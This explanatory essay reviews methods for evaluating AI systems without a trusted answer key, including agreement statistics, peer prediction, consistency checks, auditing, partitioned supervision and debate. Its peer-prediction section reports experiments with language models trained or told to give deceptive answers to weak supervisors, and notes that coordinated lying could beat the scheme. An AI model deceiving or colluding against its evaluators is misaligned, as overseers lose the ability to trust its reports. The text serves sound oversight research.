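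Human review after the fact can work as a reference standard even for an AI that outperforms people on the job, because people can often find the correct answer when they have more time. An air traffic controller has seconds to judge whether two aircraft will come too close, while a reviewer with the recording can spend an hour taking measurements from it.

Using a human-reviewed sample to correct the AI's errors fails if the reviewers cannot apply the criterion reliably even with plenty of time. Dell and Rambachan acknowledge that a sample with arbitrary errors cannot correct arbitrary errors in the AI. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, the correction may replace right answers with wrong ones. For a disease that no reader can see in an X-ray, evaluators need a biopsy or some other independent measurement.

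The criterion may also be wrong or incomplete. Dell and Rambachan note that a neural network often picks up more information than any written criterion contains, and that the extra information may suggest a better definition or be irrelevant. For example, if an AI keeps flagging aircraft that satisfy the separation minimum, it may have found a danger that the rule doesn't cover, or it may be reacting to a quirk in the radar data. The evaluators would have to investigate what those aircraft have in common, then test any revised rule on new cases.

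Dell and Rambachan reject defining the right answer as whatever a particular AI says, because each model, and even each prompt, would then define a different concept. They cite a study that repeated the labelling tasks from 21 published papers and found that a handful of rephrased prompts could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant. Physicists came to rely on the air thermometer somewhat as this definition would rely on an AI, but Regnault could rely on air because a second air thermometer, filled to a different density, gave nearly the same reading as the first.

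## What agreement and consistency can show without a trusted answer

Regnault chose the air thermometer because air thermometers agreed with each other, although he did not know the true temperature. Statisticians have since found ways to use agreement to estimate how accurate judges are when they answer the same questions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in assessing patients when nobody knows the correct answers. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, did the same for two medical tests when neither is known to be correct. These methods can show that an AI is more accurate than every expert it is compared with, but only if the judges' errors are sufficiently unrelated.

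### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose an AI (judge 1) and two air traffic controllers (judges 2 and 3) decide whether the same pairs of aircraft will conflict. Their errors are independent, and each judge is as accurate on pairs that conflict as on pairs that do not. The earlier formula for an AI's agreement with an answer key then also gives the agreement between judges 1 and 2, whose accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂:

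agreement rate = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

The algebra is simpler on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfection. Let *m* = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each judge, and *e* = 2 × agreement rate − 1 for each pair of judges. The formula then becomes

*e*₁₂ = *m*₁*m*₂

and likewise *e*₁₃ = *m*₁*m*₃ and *e*₂₃ = *m*₂*m*₃. Multiplying *e*₁₂ by *e*₁₃ and dividing by *e*₂₃ removes the two controllers:

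*m*₁² = *e*₁₂*e*₁₃ / *e*₂₃

| Judges | Agreement rate | *e* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.815 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.770 | 0.54 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.710 | 0.42 |

With these rates, *m*₁² = 0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42 = 0.81, so *m*₁ is 0.9 and the AI's accuracy is 0.95. The controllers' accuracies are 0.85 and 0.80. If the evaluators had used a controller's answers as the answer key, the AI would have scored 0.815 against the first controller or 0.77 against the second. For 1,000 pairs of aircraft, the standard error of the AI's estimated accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points.

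The square root could also be −0.9. Judges who were right 5, 15 and 20 per cent of the time would agree with each other exactly as often, because each would usually give the opposite of the right answer. So the evaluators have to know that the judges do better than guessing.

To find out only whether the AI is better than judge 2, they can simply compare how often each agrees with judge 3:

*m*₁ / *m*₂ = *e*₁₃ / *e*₂₃

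The AI agrees with judge 3 more often than judge 2 does, so the AI is more accurate than judge 2. This comparison does not use the agreement between the AI and judge 2, so it still works if those two share errors. Judge 3 can be mediocre, as long as he does better than guessing and his errors are independent of those made by the AI and judge 2.

### Errors that the judges share

Now suppose the AI learned from judge 2's past decisions and picked up some of her mistakes. They are both wrong on 37.5 of every 1,000 pairs, instead of the 7.5 expected if their errors were independent. Their accuracies are still 0.95 and 0.85, but their agreement rate rises from 0.815 to 0.875. The formula gives *m*₁² = 0.75 × 0.54 / 0.42 ≈ 0.964, which puts the AI's accuracy at 0.991 instead of 0.95.

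Judge 2's estimate rises to 0.88, while judge 3's falls to 0.775, although his answers have not changed. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) is a thesis on how such dependence affects the estimates. More data would not help, because the extra agreement would persist even with a million pairs of aircraft. The evaluators would notice a problem only if the agreement rate between the AI and judge 2 exceeded 0.889, because the formula would then give the AI an accuracy above 100 per cent.

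A fourth judge makes a better check possible. If all errors are independent, then

*e*₁₂*e*₃₄ = *e*₁₃*e*₂₄ = *e*₁₄*e*₂₃

because each product equals *m*₁*m*₂*m*₃*m*₄. With a fourth judge who is right 75 per cent of the time, the products in the example would be 0.225, 0.189 and 0.189. The mismatch reveals that judges 1 and 2, or possibly judges 3 and 4, share errors.

However many judges there are, comparing their answers would not reveal an error in information they all use. Suppose that for one pair of aircraft in ten, chosen at random, the display shows a faulty altitude that points to the wrong answer. The AI still reads the display correctly 95 per cent of the time, but its accuracy about the actual aircraft is only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The formula still gives 0.95 because it measures how well the judges read the display, and the three agreement rates have not changed. The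 check with four judges would also find nothing wrong.

### Separate rates for misses and false alarms

Real judges are rarely equally accurate on both kinds of case. Three programs that never predict a conflict always agree, so the simple formula would give each an accuracy of 100 per cent. Dawid and Skene's model avoids assuming equal accuracy by giving each judge a table of error rates. For each true answer, the table lists the probability of each answer the judge might give. The model also works for questions with more than two answers.

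The calculation alternates between two steps, which documentation from Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, describes for people who label data. The first step uses the current error rates to estimate how probable each answer is for each case, and the second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. An analyst can start with a majority vote and repeat the steps until the estimates stop changing much. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but reliable.

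The result can differ considerably from a majority vote. Suppose the AI reports a conflict and both controllers say there is none. If conflicts and non-conflicts are equally common, and the judges' accuracies are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80, the odds in favour of a conflict are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.15 / 0.85) × (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 0.84

or a probability of 46 per cent. The controllers still outweigh the AI, but only just. An AI with an accuracy of 0.97 would outweigh them both, at 59 per cent. Under a majority vote, the AI would be wrong in either case.

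Researchers now use descendants of this model to combine the verdicts of AI judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces the line from Dawid and Skene to CARE, a 2025 method designed to estimate the judges' biases and correlations without any correct answers. This requires an assumption about how errors are shared, since the faulty display can't be detected from the judges' answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* uses a limited number of known answers, and finds that correcting all the judges with these answers usually works better than keeping only the most accurate judges.

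### Two tests in two populations

With only two judges there is only one agreement rate, which is too little to determine two accuracies. Hui and Walter's solution is to use the same two tests in two populations where the disease is more common in one than in the other. Each test has a false positive rate and a false negative rate, and each population has its own share of people with the disease, which makes six unknowns. Each population also provides a table of the four possible pairs of results, three of which can vary freely once the total is known. Six numbers are just enough to find six unknowns. (Three tests in a single population also suffice, with seven of each.)

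Their example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The tests were given to 555 people in a study in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. The method estimated that 2.7 per cent of the school group and 71.7 per cent of the sanatorium group had the disease.

| | Mantoux test | Tine test |
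|---|---|---|
| False positives, estimated | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| False negatives, estimated | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| False negatives among 362 patients with a positive culture | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The last row comes from patients whose disease was proven by growing the bacteria. Its figures are close to the estimates, with standard errors of 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, but the test that misses slightly more cases differs between the two.

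That comparison is valuable because the example does not obviously meet the method's main condition, that the two tests' errors are independent. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests, so a patient whose skin reacts weakly might test negative on both. If this were common, the cultures should have revealed many more false negatives than the method estimated. They did not, but the evaluators needed an outside standard to check this.

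The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. If the tests are an AI and a controller, evaluators might choose a quiet sector and a busy one as the populations, because conflicts are more frequent in the busy one. But a controller watching 30 aircraft probably misses a larger share of conflicts than one watching ten, so the assumption would fail.

Imperfect reference standards are an old problem. Hui and Walter cite a 1971 study of computer diagnosis that treated a physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

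### Peer prediction

The statistical methods assume that the judges answer as well as they can. An AI that benefits from a high score might instead give answers it expects the evaluators to like. Economists developed peer prediction for people who might do the same. It rewards an answer for helping to predict other participants' answers, without checking whether any answer is correct.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer (the target) is, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing the answer of another participant (the source). The source's reward is

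log *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer)

The participants take turns as source and target, and each participant's score is the sum of its rewards as a source. The expert can be a small language model, since it only has to assign probabilities to texts, not solve the problem.

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the source scores ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 0.25, the source scores −0.69. A program that always answers "no conflict" scores zero because its answer gives the expert no new information, even though it would agree with most controllers most of the time.

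The reward can also favour the more accurate judge, even when no one more accurate is available to confirm that judge's answers. In the example of the three judges, suppose half of the pairs conflict and the expert knows the agreement rates. As a source for judge 3, the AI receives an average reward of 0.77 × ln(0.77/0.5) + 0.23 × ln(0.23/0.5) ≈ 0.154 per question. Judge 2 receives 0.091, because her answers predict judge 3's less well.

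### Weak experts and deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues used models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. In one experiment, they made a model with 8 billion parameters less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

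In another experiment, the participants were copies of one model, some instructed to answer honestly and others to deceive. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it tended to work better as the gap grew. The researchers explain this by noting that a capable expert can predict the target's answer by itself, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so its score depends more on whether the source is helpful or misleading.

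The individual comparisons are less consistent. An expert with 0.5 billion parameters gave the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80 per cent of questions, but an expert with 3 billion parameters from the same model family did so on only 44 per cent, which is worse than chance.

A method that rewards predictable answers might favour whatever most participants say. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families, and the trend persisted. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. But with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher once they made up at least half the group. A much smaller expert sometimes still favoured the honest models.

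Detecting a model that has been told to lie is also easier than finding out which honest model is right. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, the highest correlation for peer prediction was 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, while an ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. They point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. Across whole subject areas the correlation was 0.50, but it varied from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

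### What the incentive guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which means that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. The proof assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how likely every combination of answers is before seeing the answers. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic because models learn from different data.

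A further theorem allows priors to differ if they all come from the same distribution, do not differ too much, and the groups of participants and experts are large enough. Suppose there are four possible answers, that learning one participant's answer changes the probability of another's by at most a factor of 2.7, and that priors differ by no more than the same factor. By the theorem's formula, about 1,470 participants and as many experts are enough to ensure, with 95 per cent probability, that the possible gain from lying stays below 0.1. Fewer might be enough, but the experiments used only a handful of each. Their results are therefore evidence about the particular models tested, and the theorem does not guarantee that other models will behave the same way.

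The theorems also cover only a participant that lies alone, so several models that coordinate their lies might all gain. An honest answer can also be wrong, because it reports only what the model believes. If every participant is given the same wrong altitude, each can report its belief honestly, help predict the others' answers and earn a high reward.

### Consistency checks

Evaluators can also look for contradictions among a single AI's answers. The probability that two aircraft will conflict within five minutes cannot exceed the probability that they will conflict within ten, because any conflict within five minutes is also a conflict within ten. If an AI gives 30 per cent for five minutes and 20 per cent for ten, even a person who knows nothing about air traffic can see that at least one of the answers is wrong.

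In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method for AI systems whose individual answers people cannot judge. An evaluator chooses questions whose true answers must be related in a particular way, asks the AI each one separately, and checks whether its answers are related in that way. The evaluator has to be right about the relation but does not need to know any of the answers.

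The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. In the example, the errors in the two probabilities must add up to at least 10 percentage points. Replacing both forecasts with 25 per cent would even improve their combined Brier score whatever happens:

| What happens | Original squared errors | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict within ten minutes | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 | 0.125 |
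| Conflict within five minutes | 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 | 1.125 |
| Conflict between five and ten minutes | 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73 | 0.625 |

But the contradiction does not show which forecast was wrong. If the true probabilities were 30 and 35 per cent, the forecast for five minutes was right, and averaging made it less accurate.

### Contradictions in superhuman chess programs

Chess programs are a good test because they play far better than any person. Fluri and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). Some changes to a position cannot affect who is winning, so the program's assessment of who is winning should stay the same. These changes include rotating or reflecting the board when there are no pawns and castling is impossible, and making a move when it is the only legal one.

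| Check | Positions | Rating changes by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. A chess expert who disagreed with Leela beforehand would have had little reason to trust his own judgement over the program's, but the contradiction showed that Leela had made a mistake somewhere.

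When Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving a rating, failures became three to almost seven times rarer. A targeted search for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, also failed some of the checks. As AI systems improve, evaluators will probably have to search more deliberately for contradictions, and finding none in a random sample will be weaker evidence that a system is consistent.

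The same idea would work for air traffic. If evaluators rotate a recorded traffic picture by 90 degrees, along with the wind and the sector boundaries, the AI should predict the same conflicts.

### Forecasts from language models

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events. They counted a contradiction as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strong contradictions | Event and its opposite | Same question reworded | Quantities that can only rise or fall | Bayes' rule |
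|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question too | 2.9% | 17.3% | Not tested | 68.6% |

A model's predictions can be checked for consistency even when the right answers are unknown. For example, its predictions for the men's 100-metre world record should never rise over time, and its probabilities should follow Bayes' rule, which connects the probability of one event given another with the reverse. GPT-4 did better on such checks than its predecessor, but instructions that helped it with opposite questions did not help with the other checks. Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong contradictions between reworded questions.

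In a separate test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether suspects should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse. Evaluators could identify these contradictions without deciding who deserved bail.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) expanded the method to ten rules and measured contradictions by how much money a gambler could make from them. If an AI gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, a gambler can pay 40 cents to bet against each party, and each bet returns a dollar if that party loses. At least one party must lose, so he gets back at least a dollar for his 80 cents. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, gave noticeably contradictory forecasts for an event and its opposite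 in more than half of the cases. In 18 to 27 per cent of cases, it broke the rule that covers the five- and ten-minute forecasts.

### How newer models fare

The latest models do much better on simple rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on logical chains and mutually exclusive outcomes. On English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. But when a probability should have risen or fallen steadily with a quantity in the question, the same three models reversed the expected order in 29 to 33 per cent of comparisons.

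*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on a harder rule, the law of total probability. Suppose an AI estimates that a pilot has a 25 per cent chance of turning, and that the chance of a conflict is 4 per cent if he turns and 80 per cent if he does not. Its overall probability of a conflict should be 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 61 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 deviated least from the law, by averages equivalent to about 2 and 3 percentage points for a probability near 50 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent deviations of about 7 to 9 points. Longer reasoning did not make a model more consistent. Almost all the models passed the simplest checks, so those checks no longer distinguish between them.

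How evaluators obtain probabilities can also affect how consistent a model appears. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation were from adding up to one. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average gap was 0.12 when the model stated its probabilities in words, but 0.29 when the researchers took them from the model's first output token (a word or part of a word). A contradiction may therefore come partly from the measurement rather than from the model's interpretation.

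Contradictions remain common when a system researches each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. The probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening should add up to 1, but the total was typically off by about 0.2. When exactly one of three or more outcomes had to occur, the total was typically off by almost 0.5.

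### Consistent and still wrong

Contradictory answers prove that there is an error because they cannot all be right. Consistency proves much less, because answers can fit together without matching the actual situation. Suppose an AI reads one aircraft's altitude as a thousand feet too high. It can give a conflict a 1 per cent chance within five minutes and a 2 per cent chance within ten, and these estimates are consistent with each other. It will give the same answers if evaluators reword the questions or rotate the traffic picture, even though the aircraft will come too close. Because the error is constant, these checks miss it, just as measuring surprise did.

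A forecaster can also pass several checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always says 50 per cent gives consistent answers to reworded questions and to questions about an event and its opposite. It would fail a check on conditional probabilities, because if one event has a 50 per cent chance, and a second has a 50 per cent chance given the first, the chance of both is 25 per cent, not 50. Using many different checks makes it harder to pass this way, but any complete set of forecasts that obeys the rules of probability will pass them all, however badly it describes the world.

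Among the language models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to forecast better. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. The relationship arises partly because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues therefore adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted rules, but not reliably more accurate.

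Yuan and colleagues found the same gap between consistency and accuracy. When a language model with no special training reconciled the GPT-5.1 forecasts, the contradictions disappeared but the Brier score got 4 per cent worse. A model they trained for the task removed most of the contradictions and improved the Brier score by 9 per cent, but the improvement was less than 3 per cent when the model could not read the reasoning behind each forecast. They had also trained it on questions with known outcomes, so its greater accuracy did not come from consistency alone.

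## People as checkers of answers they could not produce

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone who is told 89 and 97 can check the answer in a minute. If interpreting a situation works the same way, people could remain the reference standard even for an AI that outperforms them, because they would only have to recognise a correct answer when the AI presents it and explains the reasons for it.

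How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it depends on the answer. If an AI warns that two particular aircraft will conflict, a controller who had overlooked them only has to look up two altitudes and two routes. If it reports that none of the 24 aircraft in a sector will conflict, the controller has to check 276 pairs, which takes about as much work as producing the report. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between tasks. A computer can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run a program to see whether it works, but open-ended tasks may have several acceptable outcomes. They add that human evaluators may need an AI's help to find errors in answers near or beyond expert level.

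Audit-then-score, partitioned supervision and debate are three attempts to reduce the human's part to something a person can still do reliably.

### Audit-then-score

An ordinary evaluation counts every disagreement with the answer key against the AI. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, let the AI contest the key first. The team, which included members of Amazon's AGI group, wanted to test AI fact-checkers on AI-written research reports, in which one sentence may combine findings from several papers. Their procedure has five steps:

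1. Experts label each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. These labels are the first answer key.
2. An AI fact-checker, called the challenger, labels the same claims.
3. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits evidence and a written rationale.
4. An auditor, usually a human expert, compares this with the rationale for the existing label and revises the key if the challenger's case is stronger.
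5. The evaluators score the challenger against the revised key.

To measure how accurate the experts were, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in their test. They made 120 of these false by altering sentences from real reports, for example by swapping the sources of two findings. The other 23 were narrow claims they had confirmed in the cited source. The experts were doctoral students who had published in the field, and each checked the three reports they felt most confident about. They knew that the test contained hidden checks and that their full pay depended on passing them.

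| Round | What the experts had to go on | Known-answer claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Their own research | 60.8% |
| 1 | Verdicts from a general research agent (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% |
| 2 | Verdicts from the team's own fact-checker (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% |
| 3 | Verdicts from the same fact-checker with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

(Another passage in the paper gives 86 per cent for round 2, a difference of one claim.)

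Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the difference between the two jobs. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor compares two finished cases.

That is plausible, but 84 per cent of the hidden claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 per cent, more than the experts did after their first audit. Some of the gain could therefore come from experts growing more suspicious, and separate scores for true and false claims would be more informative. The experts also returned to the same claims in every round, and the paper reports no comparison group that rechecked claims without an AI's evidence.

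A breakdown of the experts' decisions gives better support. Its percentages match the first audit and correspond to these numbers of claims:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right at first | 64, all still right after the audit | 23, of which the agent talked the expert out of 4 |
| Expert wrong at first | 40, of which the expert corrected 32 | 16, none corrected |

The experts alone were right on 87 of the 143 claims, and the agent alone was right on 104. After the audit, the experts were right on 115. The revised key was therefore more accurate than either the experts or the agent alone, as it must be if people are to use this procedure to judge an AI that knows more than they do.

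Auditing also changed the AI's score. The agent was right about 73 per cent of these claims, but it appeared to be right about only 56 per cent when scored against the experts' original labels, and 81 per cent when scored against the audited ones. The audited score was too high mainly because only disagreements were re-reviewed, so nobody reopened the 16 mistakes the agent shared with the experts. Without the hidden claims, the evaluators could not have known that 81 per cent was too high.

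The team's fact-checker later scored 83.4 per cent on the finished key, against 69.1 per cent for the best earlier system with the same underlying model. Some of that lead may be circular, because the key contains revisions the fact-checker proposed. A test on an existing set of expert-labelled answers avoids this problem. The fact-checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels, and Huang and colleagues set aside 14 of those cases as impossible to verify. They gave experts a random 30 of the rest without revealing the original label or the fact-checker's verdict. The experts agreed with the fact-checker on 28, though they could use search engines and language models, so they may have relied on some of the same sources.

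### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

Auditors need to understand the whole dispute, but some questions span too many fields for that. In the earlier example of an aircraft that starts to descend without permission, the explanation could be a loss of cabin pressure, a misheard instruction, a failed engine or a transponder sending a false altitude. An avionics technician might be able to rule out the transponder fault without knowing which of the other explanations is right.

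Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial answers:

1. The evaluators list *K* possible answers to each question, exactly one of them correct, and find a specialist for each option.
2. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the answer.
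3. If the specialist says yes, they have the full answer and can score the AI in the usual way.
4. If the specialist says no, they record that option as ruled out and check whether the AI had chosen it.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *q* the share of the questions in step 4 on which the AI had chosen the option that was ruled out. When the AI is right, no competent specialist rules out its answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those same options at random. The two coincide with a probability of 1/(*K* − 1), so

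*q* = (1 − *a*) / (*K* − 1)

and therefore

*a* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

(Yin and colleagues use *q* for the rate at which the AI avoided the ruled-out option, so their version of the formula looks different.)

With four options and *q* = 0.05, the AI's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. In 1,000 such questions, the AI gives 150 wrong answers and the specialists rule out a third of them, or 50. Nobody knows which of the remaining 950 answers are the other 100 mistakes. The method measures how often the AI is right, but it usually cannot confirm a particular answer.

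The derivation assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this, provided that specialists answer every question. If they decline whenever they are unsure, the assumption probably fails, because the AI's wrong answers will often be plausible ones that are hard to rule out. If specialists rule out only one in six of the AI's mistakes instead of one in three, *q* falls to 0.025 and the estimate rises to 0.925, although the AI is no better.

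Specialists' mistakes have the opposite effect, and the formula multiplies them. If 2 per cent of the options they rule out are correct, a perfect AI will have a *q* of 0.02. Its estimated accuracy is then 0.94 with four options and only 0.70 with 16. An AI that is better than the specialists can therefore still get a score that is too low.

Ruling out one option also provides less information than giving a full answer. To match the precision of one full answer, evaluators need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*a* judgements that each rule out one option, where *K* is the number of options and *a* is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 judgements with four options and an accuracy of 0.85, but 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2.

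Yin and colleagues tried the formula on multiple-choice tests with known answers. They used 300 ruled-out options for each estimate, or 120 for the smallest test, and averaged three runs. The figure after ± is the typical standard error of a single run.

| Test | Options | Estimated accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the full key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE (medical licensing) | 4 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 92.7 |
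| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 59.5 |
| MATH | 5 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.2 |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 |

The estimates were close to the true values, but their uncertainty was large. It was even larger when a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, where the estimate was 11 per cent with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Combining ruled-out options with a smaller number of full answers gave steadier results.

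No specialist took part in these experiments, because collecting real judgements on superhuman tasks would have been too expensive. Yin and colleagues instead generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys. The results therefore confirm the algebra, but not that a cardiologist can reliably say "this is not a heart problem" about a case that nobody can diagnose. Yin and colleagues reply that statisticians already have variants of the method for biased and uncertain answers. They also argue that it can extend beyond multiple-choice tests. When a large software service fails, for instance, engineers can each say whether the fault lies in their own component. But the list of possible causes must include the real one. If it does not, every specialist will say no, and with four options the formula will count the AI as right in a quarter of such cases, although it is wrong in all of them.

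### Debate and other assisted judgement

In assisted judgement, one person considers the whole question with help from an AI. Researchers test this method on questions whose answers they know but the judges do not. The judges are non-experts, standing in for future experts who may know less than the AI they judge.

The best-known form of this checking is debate, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, trace to a 2018 proposal by Irving and others. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question over several rounds, in which each can attack the other's case. A less capable judge then decides which answer is correct. Supporters hope that exposing a false claim is easier than keeping a false case consistent, which would make arguing for the truth the best way to win.

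According to Carro and colleagues, early experiments with debate had mixed results. Short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on a reading test in 2022. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, when debaters had no such advantage, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

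In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for the claim and another argued against it, while in others one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Carro and colleagues used a similar design, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing about lesser-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They collected 507 human judgements across five experiments.

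| Study | Help | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Debate helped in both studies and a single adviser did not. But judges chose between only two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. The percentages for individual judges in the 2026 study fit 53 correct answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges had not seen debated, but accuracy on those questions rose only from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, and the change was far from statistically significant.

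How debate compares with a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The published figures in Rahman and colleagues' study imply that judges reached the right answer in 84 per cent of sessions with a correct adviser and 37 per cent with an incorrect one. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would do better with it than with debate once it was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. A good AI could easily exceed that. The case for debate is therefore strongest when evaluators cannot assume that the AI is usually right, or suspect that it is trying to mislead them.

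Evaluators might replace the human judge with an AI to save time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

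### Persuasive errors and deference

People can serve as a standard only if correct arguments convince them more often than incorrect ones. Researchers can test this by comparing how often people abandon their own view when the AI is right with how often they do so when it is wrong. A high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show this, because a reviewer who accepts everything also agrees with every correct answer.

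| People who disagreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts auditing research claims | 32 of 40 (80%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Non-experts with one adviser on COVID-19 | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |

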